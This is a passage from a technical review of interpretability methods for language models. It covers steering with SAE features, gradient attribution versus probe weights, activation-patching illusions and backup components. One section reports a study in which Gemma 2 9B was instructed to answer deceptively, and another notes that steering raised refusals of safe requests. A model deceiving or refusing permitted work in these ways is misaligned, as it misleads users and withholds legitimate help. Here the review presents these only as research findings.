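Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering a form of controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in products than in research. For the council study, steering may have two advantages over prompting. The researcher can adjust its strength in small steps, and can examine the features to find aspects of civility that nobody had thought to ask for. But the researcher can also prompt the model for a slightly rude reply, so the first advantage needs to be tested.

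That test could use 100 council comments. The researcher tunes a prompt, a difference-in-means direction and the "Insults" feature on half of them, each at a mild and a strong level, then uses each method to generate replies to the other half. Raters who don't know the method or the level judge how insulting each reply is and whether it still answers the comment. If replies are rated more insulting as the feature's strength increases, the researcher has evidence of its effect on insults that does not depend on the feature's own direction. There is little reason to steer if the prompt gives the same control with fewer unintended changes to the text.

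## Predicting an edit's effect from probe weights or from gradients

Feldman and colleagues generated 607,500 replies to test 81 features. A dictionary can hold 131,000 features, so a researcher needs a way to predict which edits are worth trying that takes less compute.

A researcher can try to predict an edit's effect from a probe's weights. If a model's output tends to be 0.5 higher for every extra unit of a feature, the prediction is that adding a unit will raise the output by 0.5. A researcher can also use gradients. One backward pass through the model gives the slope of its output with respect to every entry of the activations, and these slopes can be used to estimate the effect of any small edit. Guo and colleagues made both predictions for the same edits and compared them with the edits' actual effects. The probe's predictions were usually far too large, and many had the wrong sign.

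### Two predictions for the same edit

Let H be the model's activations on a prompt, at every token after the first, and let F(H) be the output of interest. Guo and colleagues define F as the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task. An edit changes H to H + δ(H), where δ is the same on every prompt for steering but depends on how active the feature is for ablation.

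The attribution of an edit is

α = E[δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes with each entry of H. Its product with the edit is the predicted change on one prompt, and E averages over prompts. (This α is unrelated to the steering factor that Feldman and colleagues write with the same letter.)

The probe-implied change starts from an ordinary regression of the output on the feature's score, d · h, where d is the feature's decoder direction and h is the activation on the last token. If the regression has slope β, then

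ρ = β · E[d · δ_last(H)]

where δ_last is the part of the edit that falls on the last token. With a slope of 0.5 and an edit that raises the score by 2, ρ is 1. If the model's output actually rises by only 0.02 per unit along d, α is 0.04.

This comparison favors the probe, because the regression predicts the model's own output. The sparse probes in the council study predict labels that people gave the comments. Those labels would be the same whatever the model did with a feature, so these probes are even less informative about the effect of an edit.

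### Why natural prompts leave the effect open

Suppose a researcher has two prompts with activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the model's outputs are 1 and 3. The function F(x) = x₁ + t·x₂ fits these data for any number t, since x₂ is zero on both prompts. An edit that adds (0, 1) changes the output by t, which the data don't determine. Any ranking based on the observed data, including the median rank, would be the same for every t.

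Guo and colleagues prove this in general. Let V be the space spanned by the differences between activations on natural prompts, and let ζ be any direction perpendicular to V. The function

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

where x₁ is now the activation on one of the prompts, has the same value as F on every natural prompt. But the attribution of an edit is larger under F_ζ by ū · ζ, where ū is the average edit. If any part of ū lies outside V, a suitable ζ can give the attribution any size and either sign.

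In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so V had at most ten dimensions. For the median steering edit, the component outside V had more than 99.9% of the full edit's length. More prompts would help, since 1,000 comments can span up to 999 dimensions, but a single token's activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions.

The proof shows only what the data can't rule out. A probe's prediction may still be good for a real model, which may respond to unfamiliar activations much as it does to familiar ones. A researcher who has the model's weights can also compute the gradient instead of guessing.

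### Three sources of the gap

The difference between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = s + c − e

The first term, *s*, is the Stein residual. It compares the slope across prompts with the model's local slope on each prompt, and it is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations. Suppose the activation is a single number, either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and F(x) = x³. The outputs are −1 and 1, so the regression line has a slope of 1, but the local slope, 3x², is 3 at both points. For an edit that adds 1, ρ = 1, α = 3 and s = −2.

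The omitted-variable term, *c*, arises when an edit changes only part of what varies with the score in natural text, or changes something else. Guo and colleagues give the example H = (X, X), in which two coordinates always have the same value, and F = x₂, so the output depends only on the second. Because the coordinates always match, a probe that reads the first has a slope of exactly 1 for predicting the output. Steering only the first coordinate by 1 gives a probe-implied change of ρ = 1. But the edit is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 1), so their product is α = 0 and the output doesn't change.

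The gap comes entirely from the omitted variable. On natural prompts, when the first coordinate rises by 1, so does the second, which is a change of (1, 1). The edit changes only the first coordinate, by (1, 0). The missing (0, 1) times the gradient gives c = 1. In the council data, the first coordinate could be a feature for "you" and "your" and the second a feature for insults. If rude speakers always used both, the "you" feature could rank first in every fit, yet steering with it might leave the model as polite as before. Collecting more comments of the same kind would not reveal this. The researcher would need comments that contain one without the other, or would need to make an edit.

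This term also covers edits to tokens that the probe doesn't read. If a feature is never active on the last token, a probe on the last token predicts that ablating the feature will have no effect, even if its activity earlier in the prompt determines the answer.

The edit-gradient covariance, *e*, matters for ablation, where the edit differs between prompts. Suppose a feature's activation is 0 or 2, equally often, and F(x) = x²/4. The outputs are 0 and 1, so the probe's slope is 0.5. Ablation removes 1 unit on average, so ρ = −0.5. The gradient, x/2, is 0 where the feature is inactive and 1 where it is active. The products of edit and gradient are 0 and −2, so their average, α, is −1. This differs from the product of the average edit and the average gradient because the model is most sensitive to the feature on the prompts where ablation removes the most.

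In this last example, however, the probe happens to be right. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and changes nothing on the others, for an average effect of −0.5. The attribution is twice as large because it uses a slope of 1 for the whole edit from 2 to 0, while the true slope falls to zero. An attribution is reliable only if the slope hardly changes during the edit, so experiments are needed to find out whether it predicts the effects of realistic edits.

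### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks have short, definite answers, such as a country's language, the last letter of a word or the result of a subtraction. They selected features on 7,063 prompts using FDFI, which measures importance while accounting for correlations between features. They tested the predictions on 1,755 other prompts and compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because otherwise the probe would mainly have learned differences between answers.

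For steering, the median attribution was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. The median Stein residual was 58% to 92% of the coefficient, and the median omitted-variable term was 41% to 59%.

A ratio this low could result from noisy coefficients, so Guo and colleagues simulated what they would have seen if each coefficient equalled the attribution plus noise. The median ratio would have been 6.7% to 22.6%, and in every model all 20,000 simulated medians were above the real one. The evidence for individual features is weaker, since only 227 of the 756 feature-task pairs had a statistically significant gap.

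When they steered by a small amount, the attribution matched the result almost perfectly. This mostly checks the computation, since any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. Larger steps are more informative. When they added a feature at its highest natural activation, the attribution was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of the pairs, and at five times that amount, for 65% to 74%. It was still closer than the probe coefficient for at least 95% of the pairs, but that is a low standard because the coefficient's predictions were far too large.

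Ablations of single features are a fairer test because the feature's own activity determines their size. Averaged over tasks, gradients predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive on the last token. Its low score therefore comes largely from missing effects rather than predicting the wrong sign.

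Averaging the feature's score or its activation over all tokens reduced the share of pairs for which the probe did not respond to the edit from between 9% and 53% to at most 2%. But the attribution of an ablation was still typically only 6% to 30% of what these probes implied, and the signs disagreed in 16% to 54% of cases. Pooling over a whole council comment often helps a probe classify it, but would thus not make the probe's weights predict an edit's effect.

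In one of their examples, a feature's rank is a poor guide to its effect. Gemma 2 9B reads "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Of the 39 features that FDFI selected for this task, ablating the top one raises the probability to only 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raises it to 0.403, although that edit is only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201. Guo and colleagues chose the example afterwards, under a rule that required gradient-based selection to have done better on the task. On the two other prompts they show, about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the 23rd feature raised the answer's probability by only 0.014 and 0.007.

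### Whether gradients choose better features

Predictions can get the size of an edit's effect wrong and still rank features in the right order. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each method's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest response to steering. Choosing at random would succeed in about 3 of the 28.

| Size of the steering step | Attribution | FDFI | Probe coefficient |
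|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the feature's score | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| The feature's highest activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Five times its highest activation | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Gradients choose well for small and moderate edits, but at the largest step they are hardly better than chance.

In a second comparison, each method selected up to ten features per task, and the researchers ablated the whole set on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations. In 24 combinations, they also beat sets chosen by class-mean difference, the kind of statistic Feldman and colleagues use to pick candidates for their probes. They beat FDFI's sets in 23, but that advantage could be due to the choice of tasks, and FDFI did better on average on Gemma 2 2B.

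The design of this comparison favours attribution. The researchers built each attribution set to have the largest combined effect in one direction, and scored all sets by the size of their average effect. A set chosen by correlation may include features that push the answer in opposite directions and partly cancel out. Those features could still be useful individually, and Feldman and colleagues use their correlation-chosen features that way.

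A learned feature can correlate well with a true feature and still be useless for editing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used artificial data with known features. Among the learned features that correlated well with a true one, up to 77% had no causal effect in a poorly trained SAE, compared with 9% in an excellent one.

### A probe for truth

Guo and colleagues study answers to simple prompts. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) study a safety-relevant probe that detects whether a statement is true. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements "True" or "False". A dense probe on layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

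They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. The first ranking uses |w · dᵢ|, the alignment between the probe's direction *w* and the feature's decoder direction *dᵢ*. The second uses the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the feature's activation. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings, though that is far more than the 0.02 expected by chance.

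To see which ranking mattered, they ablated features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. They lengthened both lists to get more than two shared features. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating equally large sets of features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the edits had not just broken it.

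Ablating the features that only the probe ranked highly shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. Someone who monitored the probe during the edit would have concluded that the probe-only features mattered most.

The difference was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Adding shared features did not always raise the flip rate, which peaked at 31% with 96 features and fell to 10% with 126 because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

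The comparison of sets with exactly 16 features is the most instructive.

| Features ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Chosen by probe alignment and activation together | 17.6% |
| Shared by the probe and gradient rankings | 12.1% |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The gradient ranking alone did as badly as the probe ranking. This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, but the two studies use gradients differently. Tiwari and colleagues rank features by the size of the gradient alone, while the attribution of an ablation multiplies the gradient by the feature's activation and keeps the sign. A feature with a steep gradient that is almost never active ranks high by the first method but has an attribution near zero by the second. Ablating it changes almost nothing because its activation is usually already zero.

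The method that found the best set of features used no gradients of the model's output. Tiwari and colleagues learned a weight between 0 and 1 for every feature, so that the weighted contributions zᵢ(w · dᵢ) reproduced the probe's score with as few features as possible. Intervening on the 16 features with the highest weights flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction from the activations, which flipped 18.1%. So a probe and natural activations can be enough to find effective features if the method considers how active each feature is and the probe's direction affects the output. Checking the second condition requires more than the probe.

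A sparse probe on SAE features also takes activations into account, because they are its inputs. The poor result for plain alignment is therefore weaker evidence against Feldman and colleagues' ranking method than it may appear. More relevant to that method, Tiwari and colleagues found in the same study that the features most aligned with a logistic regression probe depended on the penalty. At three increasing penalty strengths, 23, 18 and 4 of the top 30 features were the same as without a penalty. Training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher throughout, so it can't determine which penalty to use, even though such a ranking depends heavily on that choice.

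Controlling the answer did not make the model more honest. The answer flipped on 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results come from one model, layer, SAE, probe and task. A forced choice between two words is also an unusually simple behaviour. A behaviour such as rudeness has no single word to promote, so it may have no counterpart to the features that push toward "False".

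### The case for selecting by correlation

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) selects features by correlation and reports that steering with them works. The method records how active each feature is while the model writes its answers, and correlates this with whether the answers are correct. It keeps positively correlated features and steers with each one at its average activation on correct answers. One version uses only the most correlated feature overall, and another uses the most correlated feature from each layer. The results for Gemma 2 2B follow.

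| Test | No steering | One feature | One feature per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 52.2% | 53.0% | 55.5% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests refused | 46.6% | 46.6% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems solved | 54.4% | 53.6% | 40.3% |

The gain on harmful requests is large, but it rests on only 108 examples. Its standard deviation between runs was 8.8 points, and that of the loss on mathematics was 24.4 points. The middle column shows that the single most correlated feature in the whole model made little or no difference on these three tests, which makes the result easier to reconcile with Guo and colleagues. The gains came from intervening at every layer at once, where many small effects can add up. A single feature clearly helped on one of the five other tests, the ambiguous questions of a social-bias test called BBQ. It raised the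 score there from 59.5% to 62.4%, about as much as one feature per layer did. These results give only limited encouragement for steering with a single feature, as in the council study.

A third version also intervenes on the best feature from each layer and keeps only those that improve results on validation data. This shows how often a high correlation leads to a useful edit. In Llama 3.1 8B, with 31 candidates per task, 27 passed for harmful requests and 24 for MMLU, but only 5 passed for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

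Correlation also did better than a selection method based on Fisher information, which reached 52.8% on MMLU. Fisher information uses squared gradients, so like the gradient ranking of Tiwari and colleagues, it measures how sensitive the output is to an edit but not the direction in which the edit would move it. This result is therefore not evidence against attribution.

The controls are weaker than they look. With randomly chosen features, accuracy on MMLU fell to 6%, and it was equally low when Cho and colleagues shuffled the labels that marked answers as correct. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, although they describe these results as close to chance. The random edits evidently stopped the model from answering properly, so beating them shows only that the selected features did less damage. A more useful comparison is with the unsteered model when it is forced to choose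 one of the four letters. In one run, steering raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3%, and forcing a choice without steering gave 55.4%, most of the same gain. However, 89% of the average improvement from steering remained when they removed all features related to formatting.

In a run at the standard strength, the model refused 60% of harmful requests, up from 46%, but it also refused 21.9% of safe requests, up from 2.4%.

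Correlation is probably a better guide to an edit's effect in CorrSteer than it was for Guo and colleagues, because CorrSteer measures features while the model writes, close to the point where they could affect the output, and correlates them with the model's own success. The council procedure does neither, and a feature that activates on a caller's rudeness need not make a council member's reply rude. A researcher could follow CorrSteer more closely by having the model write many replies without steering, rating their civility, and ranking the features by how strongly their activity during the replies correlates with the ratings.

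### Building a direction from gradients

If gradients predict the effects of edits, a researcher could also use them to construct a direction without a dictionary. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compares directions built from activations with directions built from gradients, on 15 tasks and ten language models. Each task contrasts two possible words in the same context, such as "she" and "he". The activation method averages the difference between the model's activations after reading each word. The gradient methods average the difference between the gradients for predicting each word. Some use gradients with respect to activations, and others use gradients with respect to the model's weights.

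Gradients gave the best edits, even though activations gave the best detectors. The researchers scored an edit by how far it could raise or lower the probability of the target word without making the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Simple averages of activation gradients scored about twice as high as simple averages of activations. Both edit the same residual stream, so the improvement comes from the choice of direction. This advantage largely disappeared when the researchers used all layers together instead of choosing the best one.

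SAE features had the lowest average score, 0.050. Drechsel and Herbold had selected them by how well they detected the concept, so the result repeats what AxBench found when it chose features by AUROC. The timing of the measurement explains a small part of the low score. A feature that is active after the model has read "she" may only register the word, while an edit has to act before the model writes it. Selecting features from the activations just before the target word raised the score to 0.075. Drechsel and Herbold did not try selecting SAE features by attribution, so the low score may reflect how they selected the features more than the dictionary.

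Their test also suits gradients particularly well, because the gradient measures what would make the target word more likely as the next token, and the score measures whether it became more likely. We don't yet know whether the advantage carries over to whole replies, where a council member can be rude in the third sentence without using any word chosen in advance.

### One average for many contexts

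An attribution is an average over prompts, so effects with opposite signs can cancel. If ablating a feature raises the output by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its attribution α is zero even though the feature has a strong effect on every prompt.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) develops Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to study this variation. The method ablates the same feature in many contexts where it is active and records how the scores of possible next tokens change, which gives one vector of changes per context. If the feature always has the same effect, the vectors line up along one direction. Otherwise they may spread over a few directions or scatter widely. To isolate the feature, the method compares the SAE's reconstruction with and without it, leaving the reconstruction error out of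 both versions.

They applied the method to three kinds of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and clouds with a single consistent direction were rare in all three. The researchers explain the variation with a distinction from programming. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as the country a city belongs to, while a pointer-like feature supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word. Ablating a copying feature should therefore lower the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and of "find" in another. As expected, the effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. The effects of value-like features more often had a simple structure, but it usually spanned several directions.

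The contrast between the two groups is less certain than the rarity of consistent effects, because Hoang and colleagues selected the groups by different methods and the groups differ greatly in size. In the ReLU SAE, one task gave 12,900 value-like features, while the copying task gave 5 pointer-like ones. Their finding also concerns the pattern across next-token scores, and a feature could change different words in different replies and still make every reply ruder. For an experiment on civility, it matters more whether the effect on rudeness is consistent. A researcher can check this with attribution by looking at the values for individual comments before averaging them.

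### Attribution for the council comments

The council comments have no correct answer, so the researcher has to choose an output F. The researcher could write a polite and a rude reply to each comment, similar in length and taking the same position, and let F be the log-probability of the rude reply minus that of the polite one. A backward pass then gives the gradient at each token, and its dot products with the decoder directions estimate the effects of editing all the features in the dictionary at once. The output scores of Arad and colleagues are also quick to compute, but they depend on one neutral prompt and a list of words.

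In the toy dictionary, suppose the activation is (2.1, 0.1) and the gradient of F on that token is (0.5, 0.2). Ablating the insults feature, with direction (1, 0) and activation 2.1, should change F by −2.1 × 0.5 = −1.05. The thanks feature is inactive, so ablating it changes nothing, but steering with it can still change F. Its direction is (−0.5, 0.87), so adding one unit should change F by −0.25 + 0.17, or about −0.08. A researcher who plans to steer should therefore rank features by their attribution for steering, because ranking by ablation would discard every feature that is inactive in these comments.

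An estimate of an ablation's effect has to multiply each activation by its gradient before averaging. Guo and colleagues found that multiplying the average activation by the average gradient gave the wrong sign for 4% to 26% of the pairs they tested.

The researcher can start with the features that rank highly in the sparse probes, add some that only attribution ranks highly, and drop those whose estimated effect on rudeness changes sign from comment to comment. The remaining features still need to be tested by running the edit at the planned strength. A steering factor of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation, and a gradient measured at the original activation may be a poor predictor of the effect of such a large change.

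## Testing whether the model relies on the feature

Suppose that steering with the "Insults" feature makes the council member's replies ruder on every test comment. The researcher can then use the feature to produce rude replies, but hasn't shown that the model relies on it when answering a rude comment without any intervention. If ablating the feature doesn't change the replies, the model may still rely on it.

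### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature is necessary for a behaviour if removing the feature removes the behaviour, and sufficient if adding the feature produces it. Suppose a model has two insults features, and the rudeness of its reply equals the larger of their activations. On a rude comment, both activations are 1. Ablating either feature leaves the rudeness at 1, and ablating both lowers it to 0, so the pair is necessary but neither feature is necessary by itself. On a polite comment, where both activations are 0, raising either to 1 produces a rude reply, so each feature is sufficient. On a third comment, where only the first feature is active, that feature is necessary by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat necessity and sufficiency as relative to the contexts and edits tested.

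Steering is a crude test of sufficiency because it can push a feature far beyond its natural values. Activation patching uses values from real text instead. The researcher runs the model on one text and replaces part of its activations with those from another. For example, given two council comments that differ only in an insult, the researcher would run the model on the polite one and set the "Insults" feature to its value on the rude one.

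### Edits that open a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a patch with natural values can succeed by a route that the model does not use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) and an output equal to h₂ + h₃. Text A has the activation (2, 0, 1) and text B has (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first coordinate differs between the texts but does not affect the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, with a value of 0 on both texts. Only the third makes the outputs differ.

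Now patch from A into B along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

h′ = h_B + v (v · (h_A − h_B)) = (1, 1, 0)

The output is now 1, the same as for text A, although the third coordinate is still 0. The patch took the difference from the first coordinate, which the output ignores, and wrote part of it into the second. We can detect this by patching other parts of the activation.

| Copied from A into B | Patched activation | Output |
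|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First and second coordinates | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Direction v | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Everything | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |

An ablation would not reveal the problem. If v were the decoder direction of a feature with activation √2 on text A, ablating that feature would change (2, 0, 1) to (1, −1, 1) and lower the output from 1 to 0. The feature would look both necessary and sufficient. But the ablation lowers the output only by changing the second coordinate to −1, a value it has on neither text.

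Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model is given an unfinished sentence that mentions Mary once and John twice and breaks off as John gives something to someone. The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the position of the repeated name to heads in later layers, which copy the other name. The researchers trained a direction in the hidden neurons of layer 8, which lie between these two groups of heads but had seemed unimportant for the task. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching all of the hidden neurons at once increased it by 8%.

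At least three quarters of the dimensions in that hidden layer have no effect on the layer's output. When the researchers removed the part of their direction in those dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The removed part had no effect by itself, so most of the original effect came from combining it with the rest of the direction. For a similar direction in the residual stream, the same test lowered the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and the researchers consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

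SAE features are probably at lower risk than these trained directions because an SAE learns directions that reconstruct activations, whereas Makelov and colleagues trained theirs to change the output. In the three-coordinate example, v would reconstruct text A poorly because it adds 1 to a coordinate that should be 0. The SAEs in the council study also read the residual stream. But an SAE learns from many kinds of text, and if the first two coordinates are often active together in other texts, it could learn v from those. The feature would then mislead a researcher who tests it on texts like A and B.

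*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) disputes that the original cases are illusions. It argues that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition, and that the practical examples are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues point out that in their small artificial network, rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction the faithful one. Distinguishing illusory from faithful directions therefore requires a reason to treat some parts of the network as real units. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues rely on the division into attention heads and layers.

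Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a check that doesn't require settling this dispute. They compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. The whole copy involves no training, so it shows what the network itself does with the difference between two texts. They prove that, for small changes,

effect of the direction + effect of everything else = effect of the whole

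Copying a direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole activation only if the rest of the activation pushes the output the other way. In the GPT-2 case, the rest would have to raise the preference by about 55% to turn the direction's 46.7% reduction into an 8% increase. Tanyel and Ayvaz used a common method that trains directions to produce the desired answer, and found these larger effects in most of the network locations they tested. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of copying the whole activation rather than ever larger effects.

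An SAE has no such objective, but searching 131,000 features for the one with the largest effect also favours features with exaggerated effects. A useful check is to compare the effect of copying the chosen feature's value with that of copying the whole activation. If giving a polite comment the "Insults" value from its rude partner changes the reply more than copying everything does, the difference between the two comments cannot account for the full effect. Passing this check does not show that the model relies on the feature, because in the three-coordinate example, copying the direction and copying the whole activation both change the output by exactly 1.

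### Used features that look dispensable

The name task also shows redundancy. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that GPT-2 Small prefers the correct name by a margin of 2.57, and that ablating the three attention heads mainly responsible for writing this name changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of ablating each group separately. Ablating only the first three heads would therefore wrongly suggest that they hardly matter.

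Gradients can also miss a backup. In the earlier example, where rudeness equals the larger of two activations, suppose that z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0.5. Ablating the second feature changes nothing, and its gradient is zero, so its attribution is zero. Once the first feature is ablated, though, ablating the second lowers the rudeness from 0.5 to 0. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

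They solve this by removing the known components first and then measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining component has grown. Ranking components by this increase identified the eight backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the method found backups for these particular heads and not just components that matter in any damaged model.

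The method has so far been tested on attention heads, but it would suit SAE features because the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. Testing every pair in a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 134 million ablations. With "Insults" already removed, the researcher needs at most two runs per remaining feature and could test those with similar directions or labels first.

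Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain compensation differently. They argue that the compensating components do not switch on after an ablation. They were already working against the signal, and removing the signal also removes what they were opposing. The researchers studied how four models judge whether statements are true, and varied the strength λ of the signal in the neurons that carry the verdict. At λ = 1, a neuron has its normal value. At λ = −1, it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is halfway between. Within this range, the contribution of a later component to the correct verdict was close to a straight line,

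E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is its contribution at λ = 0. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which supports the verdict less when the signal is strong and more when it is weak. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced it. The lines also predicted contributions at strengths that the researchers had not used to fit them. A line fits a permanent counterweight better than a backup that stays silent until something fails. Under either account, ablating one component understates its importance.

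Setting a feature to zero can be a larger edit than it seems. Suppose a feature has activation 3 on a rude comment and 1 on its polite partner. On this scale, an activation of 2 corresponds to λ = 0 and 1 to λ = −1, so zero corresponds to λ = −2, well beyond the polite comment's value. If the feature is inactive on the polite comment, as many sparse features would be, setting it to zero gives it exactly the partner's value. Zero-ablation is therefore a fair test of a feature that is active on only one comment of each pair. For a feature active on both, the partner's value is a better replacement. Without matched pairs, the researcher can use resample ablation, as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which replaces each activation with a random draw from the feature's own natural values.

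### Ablating features for single words

Cho and colleagues tested features for single words because it is clear what such a feature should affect, and because features for the same word can be found in different SAEs. They selected features whose decoder directions pointed towards one word's embedding and ablated each one wherever it was active. As controls, they ablated other features from the same SAE at the same tokens, using features whose average activation was within a factor of two of the tested feature's.

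The significant damage in 178 of 208 layers was measured against these controls, which had almost no effect when ablated. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference remained even among the quarter of features with the weakest activations, so strong activation does not explain it. It also remained at eight of nine layers when the researchers chose controls whose directions were as close as possible to the word's embedding. Few other features had directions nearly as close, though, so this comparison is less strict than it sounds.

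A significant effect can still be tiny. For Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, ablating a feature lowered the word's score by a median of 0.0024, which reduces the word's odds by about 0.2% if the other scores stay the same. For Llama 3.1 8B with LlamaScope SAEs, the median was 0.37, or about 31% lower odds. The test is also narrow, because it measures how the model scores the activating word as the next token, and words seldom follow themselves. It therefore shows that the feature contributes to the word's score, but not that the model needs the feature to understand a comment containing the word.

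The effects of ablating a feature depended on its layer. In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's score by 0.262 on average, compared with 0.020 in the first quarter. Early ablations disrupted later layers more, causing 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as late ones across the four combinations of model and SAE compared. This is partly because early edits have more layers after them. In a model with 26 layers, an edit in the first quarter has about 22 later layers to disturb, compared with about 3 for an edit in the last quarter. Ablating an early "Insults" feature could therefore affect much of the model's computation without greatly changing the score of any insulting word.

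To measure redundancy, Cho and colleagues applied the model's output step directly to the activation at the edited layer and checked how highly the word ranked. A feature counted as recovered if the word's average rank was at most twice its original value.

| Model | SAEs | Layers with significant damage | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
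| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

The name "recovery" is slightly misleading, because the rate is measured at the edited layer, before later layers could compensate for the edit. A high rate can mean that the rest of the activation still identifies the word, making the feature redundant. It can also mean that the feature contributed little, since the control features had recovery rates of at least 99.96%. Redundancy is the more likely explanation for Llama 3.1 8B, where the ablations lowered the word's final score considerably.

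### The same model with a different SAE

The abstract describes Gemma Scope and LlamaScope as differing on the same base model, but the experiments used LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B. The rates were 96% to 98% for those two models and 62% to 71% for Gemma 2, so the gap could come from the models, the SAEs or both. Gemma 3 1B reached 91% with Gemma Scope, so a high rate is not specific to LlamaScope.

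Two other comparisons hold the model fixed. Cho and colleagues found 627 cases in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B where a Gemma Scope SAE and a BatchTopK SAE had a feature for the same word in the same layer. A BatchTopK SAE limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens. Ablating the BatchTopK feature disturbed later layers more and lowered the word's rank more, while recovery rates were nearly equal, at 68% and 66%. These SAEs also differ in width and training, so the activation function may not be the cause. The second comparison, in layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, used SAEs of the same width and matched 142 words. Ablating JumpReLU features lowered the word's rank by an average of 311 places, compared with 200 for TopK features.

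Sparsity also mattered within a single design. With TopK SAEs on the same layer, the average drop in the word's score shrank from 0.152 with 25 active features per token to 0.036 with 100. A plausible reason is that an ablation removes only the share of a word's signal that the SAE has assigned to one feature. If one SAE puts the whole signal for "idiot" into a single feature and another SAE for the same language model divides it equally among four, ablating one feature removes all of the signal in the first case and a quarter in the second.

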